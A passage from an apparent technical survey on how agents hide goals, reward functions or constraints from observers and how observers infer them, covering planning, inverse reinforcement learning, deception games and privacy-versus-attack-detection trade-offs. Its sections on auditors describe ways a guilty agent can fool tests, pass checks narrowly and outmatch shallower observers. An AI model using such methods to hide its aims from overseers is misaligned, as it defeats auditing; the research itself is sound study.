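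An observer with a copy of the planner can also attack more directly. Because the planner always returns the same plan for the same problem, the observer can run it once for each candidate goal and see which run reproduces the record. Kulkarni and colleagues assume the observer has no copy, and suggest adding random noise to the search if it does. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, similarly object that earlier methods in general fail once the observer learns the agent's strategy. Their own methods are meant to protect the agent as far as possible whatever the observer does.

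An observer who reruns the planner cannot identify the real goal if the agent's behaviour is secure in Chakraborti and colleagues' sense, meaning that the record is the same whichever goal is real. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a way to achieve this. The agent picks one of the k goals at random, runs the planner as if that were the true goal, and notes the observations that the resulting plan would produce. It then carries out a plan that reaches its real goal but produces the same observations. In the blocks example, an observer who reran the planner might find that the record matches the plan for "D on C", but this would be the robot's real goal only one time in three.

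Every goal in the group now produces the same records with the same probabilities, so within the group the mutual information between goal and record is zero, and the record satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. The choice of group must not depend on which member is the real goal, or the group itself would be a clue. The observer's success rate of 1/k also requires the k goals to be equally likely to begin with.

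### The price in time

An agent that hides its goal from an observer who sees every move takes longer to reach it. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2017), in *Delay-Predictability Tradeoffs in Reaching a Secret Goal*, calculate how much longer. Their agent moves along the links of a network towards a secret location. The adversary knows the network and the agent's strategy, watches every step, and may guess the location once, at any time up to the agent's arrival. The prediction risk q is the probability that the guess is correct.

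If the agent can move between any two locations in one step, it can pick k − 1 random locations, add its goal, and visit all k in random order. The adversary can do no better than guess one of the k, so it is right with probability q = 1/k. The agent needs about k/2 steps on average to reach its goal, so halving q roughly doubles that time.

Much the same holds for any connected network. Let w be the average number of steps that the agent is willing to take, and d the network's diameter, which is the largest number of steps between any two locations by the shortest route. If all n locations are equally likely goals and w is more than d but no more than n, the lowest risk that the agent can achieve lies between

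1/(2w + 1) ≤ q ≤ 2/(w − d)

In a network of 100 locations with a diameter of 4, an agent that takes an average of 44 steps can keep the risk to at most 5 per cent, and one that takes an average of 84 can keep it to at most 2.5 per cent. No strategy can reduce the risk below 1.1 per cent with 44 steps or 0.6 per cent with 84.

The lower bound comes from a simple strategy in which the adversary waits for the agent's most likely arrival time and guesses that the agent's position at that moment is its goal. Arrival times spread evenly over 2w steps average about w, so an agent that takes w steps on average cannot spread its arrivals much more thinly. The most likely arrival time therefore has a probability of at least 1/(2w + 1), and the adversary's guess is right at least that often.

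Tsitsiklis and Xu prove the upper bound by constructing a strategy for the agent. They take a round trip that visits every location and uses each of n − 1 links twice, then cut it into 2(n − 1) overlapping segments of r = w − d stops each. Every location lies on at least r of these segments. The agent picks a random segment that contains its goal, walks to the start of that segment in at most d steps, and follows it. Even if the agent announced the segment in advance, the adversary would guess the goal with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(nr), which is just under 2/r.

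If some goals are more likely than others, the adversary can ignore the agent's movements and guess the most likely one. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of heading for a particular location can't reduce the risk of a correct guess below 30 per cent, no matter how long it wanders.

*Anonymous Stochastic Routing* (Erturk and Xu, 2020) adds chance to the agent's movements. With probability ε, a step goes to a random neighbouring location instead of the intended one, as when a road is blocked or a computer link fails. An agent that keeps trying to follow a planned decoy route wastes time, because the adversary can disregard the random detours. On a fully linked network with ε = 0.5, each planned step takes about two attempts, so twenty steps give only as much secrecy as ten would without the noise, a risk of about 5 per cent.

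The better strategy is to use the noise as cover, by adding deliberate random steps that the adversary cannot distinguish from accidental ones. The risk then has the form

q = O(1/(delay − cost of uncertainty))

so it falls roughly as one over the spare delay, and noise uses up a fixed part of the agent's time instead of multiplying it. The following table gives the formulas that Erturk and Xu derived for very large networks, leaving out terms that vanish or become very small, with the result for ε = 0.5 and an average delay of 20 steps.

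| Network | Lowest prediction risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every location linked to every other | About 1/(2w − 1 − c/(2w − 1)) | 2.6% |
| Each location linked to a share p of the others (here 20%) | At most 1/(2w − (1 + c)/p) | 4.0% |
| Few links, arranged in tightly connected clusters | At most 1/(2w − 1 − c) | 2.7% |

Here c = ε/(1 − ε)², which is 2 in the example. It rises quickly with the noise and reaches 90 when ε = 0.9. At that noise level, the formula for the fully linked network applies only to agents that can spare more than 46 steps.

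### The price in stability

For robots and aircraft, hiding a goal also conflicts with stability. Engineers normally want a controller to be stable, so that the vehicle returns to its course after a gust of wind or a bump. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2026) point out in *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* that corrections that always pull the vehicle towards one course let an observer work out where it is going. The observer's estimate improves as the vehicle gets closer to its goal.

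Their simulated observer keeps 2,000 hypotheses about where the target is, how large it is and when the agent means to arrive. After every measurement, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the agent's position well. The agent blends two movements. One leads towards a point in the middle of all the positions that the hypotheses predict, where a measurement does least to tell them apart, and the other leads back to the planned path. The weight on the obfuscating movement is μ, and it can be at most

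μ_max = (allowed deviation − possible drift) / (distance from the planned position to the uninformative point)

or 1 if that is smaller. If the agent may stray 3 metres from its path, could drift by 0.05 metres, and the uninformative point is 10 metres away, μ can't exceed 0.295. A tighter limit on deviation leaves less room to hide.

Sometimes no value of μ meets both requirements. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to resolve the conflict on a 75-second trip of about 53 metres. When the agent put secrecy first, the observer's estimate was too close to the truth for 7.0 per cent of the time, and the agent was outside its permitted corridor for 5.5 per cent. When the agent put the corridor first, it stayed inside throughout, but the estimate was too close for 8.2 per cent of the time. Putting secrecy first therefore reduced the time the estimate was too close by less than one second, while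 the agent spent about four seconds outside the corridor.

The difference in secrecy is only slightly larger than the stated margins of about 0.9 points on each figure, so it is weak evidence about the size of the trade-off. Wang and colleagues also do not prove that strict stability makes hiding impossible. They say a proof would require further results on how quickly the observer's estimates converge. Their observer is easier to fool than the one in Tsitsiklis and Xu's game, because it assumes that the agent is heading for its goal in the normal way, while the agent works from a model of the observer's hypotheses. The paper leaves open how a real agent would know those hypotheses.

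### The same behaviour in front of an auditor

These methods work the same way whatever the observer's reason for wanting to know the goal. On the 5-by-5 grid, an auditor who watches the hiding agent start from the middle of the bottom row also has to wait for the fifth move to learn its goal. The β in the agent's objective penalises information about the goal, whoever receives it.

Tsitsiklis and Xu use law enforcement as their main example of the adversary. A criminal moves between several places, one of which holds drugs or explosives, and the police can carry out only one raid before the criminal changes their methods. In another example, a small firm hides its product plans from a competitor. The same bounds apply in both cases, so in the network of 100 locations, an agent that accepts 44 steps keeps either adversary's success rate at or below 5 per cent.

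The secure version of the k-ambiguous plan can prevent an auditor from telling guilty agents from innocent ones. If the forbidden goal is one of the k goals in the group, any test will flag guilty agents at the same rate as innocent agents whose goals are in that group.

Waiting until the agent has finished helps the auditor in some cases. On the grid, the agent ends in its chosen corner, so anyone who looks afterwards knows the goal. But Erturk and Xu's agent can carry on past its destination, and even though their adversary sees the whole route before guessing, the risk of a correct guess still falls in inverse proportion to the spare delay. A k-ambiguous plan also leaves the goal hidden after the last action. Auditors often can't wait that long anyway. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, in *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications*, study a defender who must identify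 an attacker's target early enough to protect it.

Honest agents could help the auditor by following plans that leave several lawful goals possible as decoys but rule out the forbidden one. A guilty agent can't do the same, because the goal it actually achieves always remains in the observer's set of possible goals. If every honest agent followed such a plan, the auditor could flag every record that fits the forbidden goal and clear the rest, while a rival would still not know which lawful goal an honest agent had. This works only if the sensors can distinguish the forbidden goal from the lawful ones, and honest agents might have to take extra steps.

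It also doesn't help an observer who needs to know the exact goal. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) presents a way to find plans that leave at least k goals possible for an enemy and at most j for a friend. If j is smaller than k and both observers know the same things, such a plan can exist only if they see different records.

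## Inferring a hidden goal, and how the hiding agent responds

To judge which goal is most likely, an observer has to assume something about how agents behave. Most methods assume that an agent usually prefers to reach its goal with less effort. A hiding agent can run the same methods on the actions it is considering and choose ones that would lead an observer to infer the wrong goal.

### Comparing the cost of plans

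In 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed how to recognise goals with an ordinary planning program. For each candidate goal G, the observer runs the planner twice, as *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) describes. One run finds the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions. The other finds the cheapest plan for G that departs from them, which *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) calls the counterfactual plan. The observer then subtracts:

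Δ(G) = cheapest cost with the observed actions − cheapest cost without them

If G is the agent's goal, Δ(G) is how far the agent has gone out of its way. The observer turns it into a probability of seeing the observed actions O:

P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + e^(θΔ(G)))

where θ expresses how strongly the observer expects the agent to avoid extra costs. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal.

In the 5-by-5 grid of the previous section, the agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, six moves from either top corner, and each top corner is equally likely to be its goal. If it first moves left, it can still reach the left corner in six moves in total, so Δ is 0 for that goal. Reaching the right corner would take eight moves, compared with six by another route, so Δ is 2. With θ = 1, the probability of observing the move left is 0.5 if the goal is the left corner and 0.12 if it is the right,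 which makes the left corner 81 per cent likely to be the goal. If the agent had first moved up, Δ would have been 0 for both goals, and they would have remained equally likely.

Now suppose that the agent wants the right corner and is willing to spend two extra moves. It goes one step left, four up and three right:

| After the agent has moved | Δ for the left corner | Δ for the right corner | Probability of the right corner |
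|---|---|---|---|
| One step left | 0 | 2 | 19% |
| Four steps up | 0 | 2 | 19% |
| One step right | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Two steps right | 4 | 2 | 87% |
| Three steps right, to the corner | 6 | 2 | 98% |

The observer favours the wrong corner for five of the eight moves. The formula allows for inefficient agents, and *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) presents the cost difference as a method for such agents. But the formula treats a detour as a mistake that becomes less likely the larger it is, and this agent takes the detour because it gains from it. The observer could lower θ to allow for larger detours. With θ = 0.1, the first step to the left would mislead the observer much less, giving the left corner a probability of only 53 per cent, but the observer would learn just as little from an honest agent that took the same step.

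Every route has a last deceptive point, after which the true goal is the most likely one. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) attributes this observation to Masters and Sardina. They also found that an agent close enough to its goal gains nothing from further deception and should head straight there. In the example, the last deceptive point is the middle of the top row, two steps from the corner.

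The calculation takes too long for most real-time uses, even with planners that settle for approximate answers, according to *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019). Observers therefore sometimes compute the costs in advance. Masters and Sardina also proposed a simpler formula that uses only the first and latest observations, as *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) explains. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still represents the observer as a recogniser that compares plan costs.

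### Inferring a reward function

Goal recognition needs a list of candidate goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers, from observed behaviour, a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible. A seller could use it to estimate how much a buyer cares about price, delivery time and quality without listing every combination beforehand.

Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, used it on an opponent in a combat game. Their method goes as follows:

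1. Start with a random reward function.
2. Compute a good policy for that reward function, and record the situations it leads to.
3. Compare these with the situations the real agent got into, and raise the reward for those that the real agent reached more often.
4. Repeat until the two sets of situations nearly match.

The experiment used 36 simulated battles, in which the opposing force assaulted 12 times, attacked from the side 13 times and fell back 11 times. The observer had every soldier's position and health, recorded every three seconds. A reward function based on six features, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, was learned from each battle. These functions differed enough for the strategies to be identified by plotting, by clustering and with a trained classifier. None of the simulated forces tried to hide its strategy, so the experiment provides little evidence about an opponent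 that does.

An agent's reward function is more useful to a rival than a list of its habits, because it also predicts what the agent will do in new circumstances. But behaviour never completely determines the reward function. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any observed behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Inference methods therefore add assumptions, such as that the agent is more likely to choose actions with higher expected reward.

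### Testing whether any goal fits

Economists have an older test, which first checks whether the agent is pursuing any consistent goal at all. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents it as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The observer sees N purchases. On occasion k, the prices are p_k and the agent spends its whole budget on a basket of goods x_k. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function, increasing in every good, explains all the purchases if and only if there are numbers φ_k and positive numbers λ_k such that, for every pair of occasions k and s,

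φ_s ≤ φ_k + λ_k p_k · (x_s − x_k)

Here φ_k is the utility of basket k, and λ_k is what an extra dollar was worth to the agent on that occasion. The product p_k · (x_s − x_k) is how much more basket s would have cost than basket k at the prices of occasion k. If basket s would have cost less than basket k, which the agent chose, the agent must value s less.

Suppose a purchasing agent spends 20 dollars on steel and copper on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, a kilo of steel costs 1 dollar and a kilo of copper 2 dollars. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped. The table shows three ways it might spend the money.

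| Monday's steel and copper | Tuesday's steel and copper | Cost of either basket on the other day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg and 5 kg | 5 kg and 10 kg | $25 | Passes, with $5 to spare |
| 8 kg and 6 kg | 6 kg and 8 kg | $22 | Passes, with $2 to spare |
| 4 kg and 8 kg | 8 kg and 4 kg | $16 | Fails |

In the last row, the agent could have bought Tuesday's basket on Monday for 16 dollars, so it must prefer Monday's basket. But it could also have bought Monday's basket on Tuesday for 16 dollars, which implies the opposite preference, so no utility function is consistent with both choices.

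The observer can check the inequalities by linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear conditions. Ten purchases give about 100 inequalities in 20 unknowns. If the inequalities have a solution, it also gives a utility function that fits the purchases. This function is never unique, because any other function that ranks the baskets in the same order fits equally well.

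Unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, this approach lets the observer experiment. For example, a seller can set the prices that reveal the most about the buyer. Krishnamurthy's main application is radar, where a drone's manoeuvres correspond to prices and the radar's signals to purchases. When measurements are noisy, the observer can choose manoeuvres that maximise the detection rate for a given false-alarm rate. Krishnamurthy also extends the test to check whether several radars are coordinating their responses, which is similar to an auditor checking whether buyers are fixing prices.

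### Passing by a small margin

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the test to hide an agent's strategy. In their set-up, the observer's probes determine what the agent wants to maximise on each occasion, a known function u_k. The secret is the constraint on the agent's resources, g(x) ≤ γ_k. The inequalities are Afriat's with the roles of utility and budget exchanged:

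g_s ≥ g_k + λ_k [u_k(x_s) − u_k(x_k)]

If another response would have served the agent better than the one it gave on a particular occasion, that response must have needed more resources than the agent had.

The margin is the smallest amount by which the agent's true constraint satisfies these inequalities. An explanation that passes with a large margin gives the observer high confidence. The agent therefore reduces the margin in three steps:

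1. It computes its best responses and the margin they would have.
2. It looks for the smallest changes to its own limits γ_k that would cut the margin by a chosen fraction η.
3. It gives the responses that are best under the changed limits.

The agent behaves normally when η = 0, and its true constraint no longer passes the test when η = 1. In the metals example, an agent that would naturally buy the baskets in the first row could instead buy those in the second. This cuts the gap from 5 dollars to 2, so η is 0.6 by that measure, but the agent gets a mix of metals that suits it less well. In Pattanayak and colleagues' radar example, hiding weakens the signal relative to noise and interference.

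The observer and the hiding agent thus solve the same inequalities for different unknowns. The observer knows the responses and solves for the goal or constraint behind them, while the agent knows its goal or constraint and solves for the responses. In goal recognition on the grid, the observer likewise compares goals for a fixed route, while the agent compares routes for a fixed goal. An auditor who publishes a test therefore lets guilty agents check whether they will pass it.

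Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the observer keeps using the same test. They mention a game between the two sides as a possible extension but don't analyze it. In such a game, an observer who knew the usual margins might become suspicious of an agent that kept passing the test narrowly.

### Experiments with private reward functions

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested two agents that hide their reward function in different ways. Both start with the real reward function and several bogus ones, and know how much future reward to expect from each action under each function. The ambiguous agent estimates what an observer would believe after each possible action. Among the actions that make progress towards its real goal, it picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It drops a bogus goal that is no longer plausible, which prevents endless zigzagging. The irrational agent gives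 some weight α to actions that make no sense for any of the goals.

The agents travelled across 40 maps, most of them 49 by 49 squares, and 10 layouts of the video game Pacman. As they moved, a recognition program that did not account for deception estimated the probability of each goal. Liu and colleagues scored deceptiveness as the probability of the most likely bogus goal minus that of the real one, averaged over the route. Honest agents scored −0.24, ambiguous agents −0.16, and the two irrational agents −0.13 and −0.009. Even the most deceptive agent only made the real goal look, on average, about as likely as the strongest bogus one, and in some cases its route was more than four times as long as the honest one.

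People inferred the agent's destination less accurately than the program did, even when the agent was honest. Liu and colleagues recruited 69 participants online, warned them that the agent might hide its destination, and showed each of them 38 partial routes. After seeing a quarter of a route, participants did little better than chance. Early on, they tended to believe that an honest agent was heading somewhere else. Liu and colleagues suspect that participants expected a decoy. Participants earned only 4 dollars each, so people with more at stake might do better.

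In these trials the observer saw one route at a time. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, considered an observer who collects many routes and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them. They proved that making behaviour as random as possible for a given minimum reward, much as Savas and colleagues do, fails against such an observer.

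Suppose rangers patrol three areas with animals worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and want to hide these values from poachers. The most random patrol that earns a given average reward visits each area with a probability proportional to e^(λ × value). With λ = 1, the rangers make 67, 24 and 9 per cent of their visits to the three areas. With λ = 0.1, they make 37, 33 and 30 per cent. The second patrol is much more random, but a poacher who counts visits for long enough can still rank the areas correctly, because the rangers hide the ranking only if they are equally likely to visit each area.

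Chirra and colleagues proved the same for whole policies. An observer who knows how often the agent visits each situation and uses a common form of inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, however low the minimum reward. In their experiments, ten recorded runs were enough to recover a reward function whose best policy earned almost as much as the best policy for the true one.

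Another defence adds noise during training to give differential privacy. Chirra and colleagues object that its guarantee covers reward functions that are numerically close, which may rank policies in the same way. They also trained a noisy agent five times at each noise level and found that its reward varied so much that a user could not easily choose a level that balanced privacy and reward well.

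Their own method, Max Misinformation, avoids this problem by setting the minimum reward directly. It also gives the agent an "anti-reward" for doing what the best policy would not do, and maximises this while keeping the real reward at or above the minimum. The rangers would often visit worthless areas as well as valuable ones. Chirra and colleagues tried two versions. One measures distance from the best policy by the paths the agent takes, and the other by how often it visits each situation. The table gives the correlation between the recovered and true reward functions, so lower numbers mean more privacy.

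| Environment | Noise method | Max Misinformation, by paths | Max Misinformation, by visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random decision problems | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four Rooms | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The path-based version does as well as the noise method or slightly better, and the other version does clearly worse. A stronger reason to use the new method is that its user can set the minimum reward.

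Chirra and colleagues also tried two observers who knew about the deception. Each observer sorted the situations the agent visited into groups and inferred a reward function from one group, which one observer chose at random and the other chose because the agent visited it most. Both did worse than the observer who suspected nothing. Both methods are rather crude. A more capable observer could run Max Misinformation on each candidate reward function and see which result matched the record, like the observer with a copy of the planner in the previous section.

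*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) gives the agent a better model of its observer than earlier work did. The observer sees only part of what happens, and the agent knows exactly which part, so it can update its estimate of the observer's beliefs after every step and plan around them. The paper uses this to make the agent's behaviour easier to read, but the same agent would hide its goal if its reward increased with the observer's uncertainty.

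### Buyers who mislead and sellers who doubt

An observer who knows that agents hide their goals can allow for it. If a quarter of agents on the grid make their first move away from their goal corner and the rest move towards it, the observer should put the probability that the goal is the left corner at 75 per cent after a step to the left. If half of the agents moved away, the first step would carry no information. But if all of them did, the observer could reverse the inference, and the goal would be as obvious as if nobody had pretended.

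The agent can anticipate this too, and so on. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models the first few rounds of this reasoning as a game between a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, and the distance walked is subtracted from the buyer's payoff. The seller sees the choice and sets prices for a second apple and orange, and the buyer must buy one of them. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

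The buyers and sellers differ in how deeply they reason about each other. The lowest-level buyer takes whichever fruit is best at the moment. The lowest-level seller assumes it faces this kind of buyer and infers the buyer's tastes by inverse reinforcement learning. The next buyer plans around that seller's inference, the next seller accounts for that buyer's planning, and a third buyer plans around the second seller.

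In a simplified version, buyers never make mistakes and all values are equally likely. The apple is 6 steps away and the orange is 4. A naive buyer goes for the apple if they value apples above 6. A naive seller who sees this choice earns the most on average by charging 6.50 for an apple and 3.50 for an orange. If the buyer goes for the orange, the seller's best prices are 4 for an apple and 6 for an orange.

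Suppose a buyer values apples at 7 and oranges at 3. If it takes an apple first for 6, it gains 1, then gains another 0.50 by buying a second apple for 6.50. If it takes an orange first, it loses 1 but can then buy an apple for 4 and gain 3. Pretending to prefer oranges therefore earns it 2 instead of 1.50. The same trick is profitable for every buyer who values apples between 6 and 7.25.

A sceptical seller knows this, so when a buyer takes the orange, the seller concludes only that the buyer values apples below 7.25, rather than below 6, and charges 4.31 for an apple instead of 4. When a buyer takes the apple, the seller concludes that the buyer values apples highly and charges 7.25. The next buyer on the ladder responds by taking the orange as a pretence if it values apples at up to 7.47. Further steps up the ladder raise the cut-off towards 7.6, where it stops.

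In this example the seller always learns something, because the walk discourages pretending. The first choice gives the seller 0.97 bits of information about the naive buyer's tastes and 0.85 bits about those of the first buyer who pretends, and the figure settles at about 0.80. Alon and colleagues found the same pattern in their fuller model, where more sophisticated buyers reduce the mutual information between their preferences and actions, and suspicious sellers reinterpret the signals or ignore them. Strouse and colleagues had to reward their agents for hiding, but these buyers hide their preferences because it gets them better prices.

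*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports simulations in which overly cautious agents wrongly conclude that a sincere partner is tricking them, and do worse as a result. In the simplified fruit market, a seller who trusts the first pretending buyers earns about 4 per cent less than it could, and one who suspects naive buyers earns about 2 per cent less. A seller choosing between the two price lists should use the sceptical one when more than about 37 per cent of buyers pretend.

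### When the observer is outmatched

A seller who reasons one level less deeply than the buyer can't work out what the buyer is doing, because each agent in this type of model can represent only agents that reason less deeply than itself. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) argue in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that this limit is logical. To model a deeper reasoner, an agent would have to model that reasoner's model of the agent, which would take it outside the hierarchy of reasoning levels.

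The main example is a game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes there are three types of sender. Two are selfish and begin with offers close to zero, but refusals can push them to offer more. The third makes offers at random, so refusals don't affect them.

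The deceptive sender is selfish and reasons one level deeper than the receiver. It opens with a generous offer, which a selfish sender of the known types would almost never make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts whatever it offers next, and the sender then cuts its offers sharply. Depending on its type, the sender keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

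More evidence doesn't help the receiver as long as it compares only the three types, because the true explanation is not among them. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so a sequence of very low offers is as likely as any other. As the offers accumulate, the receiver becomes more confident in a wrong explanation.

But the receiver can notice that the offers don't look random. Suppose that, after the first round, the sender never offers more than a tenth. A random sender would do this in only about one game in 140 million. Alon and colleagues add a check that compares the sender's behaviour with what the receiver expects. If the two differ too much, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing to play on even if that lowers its own payoff. They report fairer outcomes and less exploitation,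 both in this game and in a zero-sum game.

The receiver learns that something is wrong but not what the sender wants. This could be enough for an auditor deciding which agents to investigate, though not for a rival who needs to know a price ceiling. The auditor would need a good idea of how honest agents behave, since an honest agent with an unusual goal would also set off the check.

In the evolutionary model in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020), individuals who reason more deeply can sometimes deceive others about their preferences, but the extra cognition lowers their fitness. Under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. Alon, Schulz and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average, so an agent that reasoned three or four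 levels deep would outmatch most human observers.

Such an agent could also plan around the anomaly check, but this would limit how much it could take. To pass for a random sender in the 12-round game, it would have to spread its offers evenly between nothing and the full amount, which would give the receiver half of the money on average.

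## Private messages and the detection of attacks

Agents that cooperate also send each other data, which can reveal as much as their actions do. Suppose a power company reports the state of its generators to a neighbouring company. The reports help the neighbour keep its part of the grid stable, but they also show which plants the company is running hard, and perhaps which contracts it is trying to win. The neighbour can also use the reports to detect attacks, because if someone tampers with its own generators, its instrument readings will no longer match those it expects from the reports.

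An agent can withhold data in three ways and still cooperate. It can send fewer measurements, add random noise to the ones it sends, or work with other agents to compute a result, such as a total, that reveals none of their individual figures. Cryptographers call the third method secure aggregation.

### What noise costs the auditor

Suppose the neighbour checks the difference between its own reading and the value that the company's report predicts. The difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises its mean from 0 to 3. For a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the neighbour sets its alarm threshold at 1.645. During an attack, the difference exceeds this threshold and triggers the alarm about 91 per cent of the time.

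The company now adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to its reports. Variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or 2.24. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, the neighbour must raise the alarm level to 3.68. An average attack no longer reaches it, and the detection rate falls to about 38 per cent.

Repetition helps both sides, as it did with the differential-privacy bounds earlier. If the attack continues and the company draws new noise for each report, the neighbour can average five differences and again catch 91 per cent of attacks. But if the company's output stays steady, a rival can also average five reports, which reduces the error from noise in its estimate of that output from 2 to 0.9.

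### Sharing measurements between connected systems

Katewa, Anguluri and Pasqualetti (2020), in *On a Security vs Privacy Trade-off in Interconnected Dynamical Systems*, study this problem for any number of connected systems. Each system has a state, such as the angles and speeds of its generators, which changes according to

x₁(k+1) = A₁x₁(k) + B₁x₋₁(k) + a(k) + w(k)

Here x₁ is the state of system 1 at time step k, x₋₁ is the state of all the other systems, a is a possible attack and w is random disturbance. System 1 knows A₁ and B₁, so it knows how its neighbours' states would affect it, but it doesn't know those states or how they evolve. Each neighbour therefore sends a message

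ỹ = Sy + r

where y is its measurements, S selects which of them to send, and r is added noise. The neighbours also disclose S and the size of the noise.

In this model, System 1 needs its neighbours' messages to find out whether it is under attack, but the neighbours try to keep it from learning their states.

Katewa and colleagues measure privacy by the error in system 1's estimate of a neighbour's state from the messages. One way of sharing is more private than another if it sends only part of the same information and leaves at least as large an error in what system 1 can still estimate. Suppose a neighbour has two measurements, each with an error variance of 1. If it sends both with added noise of variance 1, system 1 can estimate each with an error variance of 2. If it sends only the first, with added noise of variance α, the error variance is 1 + α. The second arrangement is more private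 if α is at least 1. If α is smaller, neither is more private, because the second arrangement hides one value completely but makes the other easier to estimate. Unlike differential privacy, this measure assumes that system 1 has no other source of information.

To look for an attack, system 1

1. collects its own measurements and its neighbours' messages over several time steps,
2. estimates the neighbours' states as well as it can, and subtracts their expected effect from its own measurements,
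3. discards every combination of its measurements that the neighbours' unshared states could have affected, and
4. scales the remaining values by their known noise, squares them, adds them up, and raises the alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

Step 3 can discard the attack too. In one example, system 1 has three states and its neighbour has two. The neighbour's first state pushes on system 1's first state, and its second state pushes on system 1's second. The attack also pushes on system 1's first state. If the neighbour shares only its second state, system 1 can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary push by the neighbour, and no attack of this sort is detectable, however large. If the neighbour shares only its first state, the attack remains visible. The neighbour sends one measurement in both cases, so detection depends on which one it sends.

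### When more privacy improves detection

The total in step 4 follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. The number of variables, q, is the number of independent observations of a possible attack that remain after step 3. The total averages q without an attack and q + λ with one, where λ measures the strength of the attack's effect relative to the noise.

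Katewa and colleagues prove that more private sharing never increases q or λ. A lower λ makes an attack harder to detect, but for a given λ, a lower q makes it easier, because the test adds up fewer values that contain only noise. More privacy therefore improves detection exactly when the gain from a lower q outweighs the loss from a lower λ.

The simulation uses a standard model of a power network with ten generators, divided among three companies. The first company looks for attacks on its own three generators with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With full sharing, q is 18. If one neighbour leaves out one of its generators, q falls to 12, and if both do, it falls to 6. In each case where they withhold something, the neighbours also add noise to what they still send. The following table shows the results of the chi-squared formulas for these values of q.

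| What the neighbours share | q | Alarm threshold | Detection rate if λ = 10 | λ needed for a 42% detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 18 | 28.9 | 42% | 10 |
| All but one generator | 12 | 21.0 | 50% | 8.4 |
| All but two generators | 6 | 12.6 | 64% | 6.3 |

With full sharing, an attack with λ = 10 produces an average total of 28, just below the threshold. With two generators left out, the average falls to 16, but this is above the new threshold of 12.6. If withholding the data reduces λ from 10 to 8, the company still detects more attacks than it did with full sharing, but it detects fewer if λ falls to 5.

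Step 3 thus improves detection when most of the attack's effect shows up in the measurements it keeps and the discarded ones would have added mainly noise. If the effect shows up mostly in the discarded measurements, the attack becomes harder or impossible to detect.

The auditor does better with less information only because the test treats every direction of attack alike. This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, since an auditor with all the measurements could ignore some of them and run the same test. If the company knew in advance what pattern an attack would follow, it could look for that pattern alone. The detection rate would then depend only on λ, and more privacy could never improve it. An attack with λ = 10 would be caught about 94 per cent of the time for any q. Katewa and colleagues also attribute the surprising result to the test not being the best one for every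 attack, and note that no single test is.

Added noise has no such benefit. If the neighbours send the same measurements with more noise, q stays the same and λ can only fall. In the simulation, detection of an attack on one generator declined steadily as the neighbours added noise. A company that must protect its data should therefore consider withholding some measurements before adding noise to all of them, provided the remaining measurements would still reveal the attacks it worries about.

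If the neighbours do use noise, they can choose how to distribute it across their measurements. Katewa and colleagues find the noise that does least harm to detection while achieving a required level of privacy. However, they measure privacy by the total error across all the values a neighbour shares. The best solution by this measure may put all the noise into one combination of measurements and leave the others as accurate as before, which will not satisfy an operator who wants to protect every generator.

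### Noise of known and unknown size

Sometimes the rival is a third party listening in on the messages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Privacy and Security Trade-off in Interconnected Systems* and ask what happens if the neighbours hide even the size of the noise from each other.

A system cannot detect an attack by itself if the attacker changes its control signal and also subtracts the effect of that change from its sensor readings, because the readings then look normal. But the system is physically connected to its neighbours, so its true movement affects them. If it sends them an estimate of its state based on the false readings, they can detect that the estimate does not match those effects.

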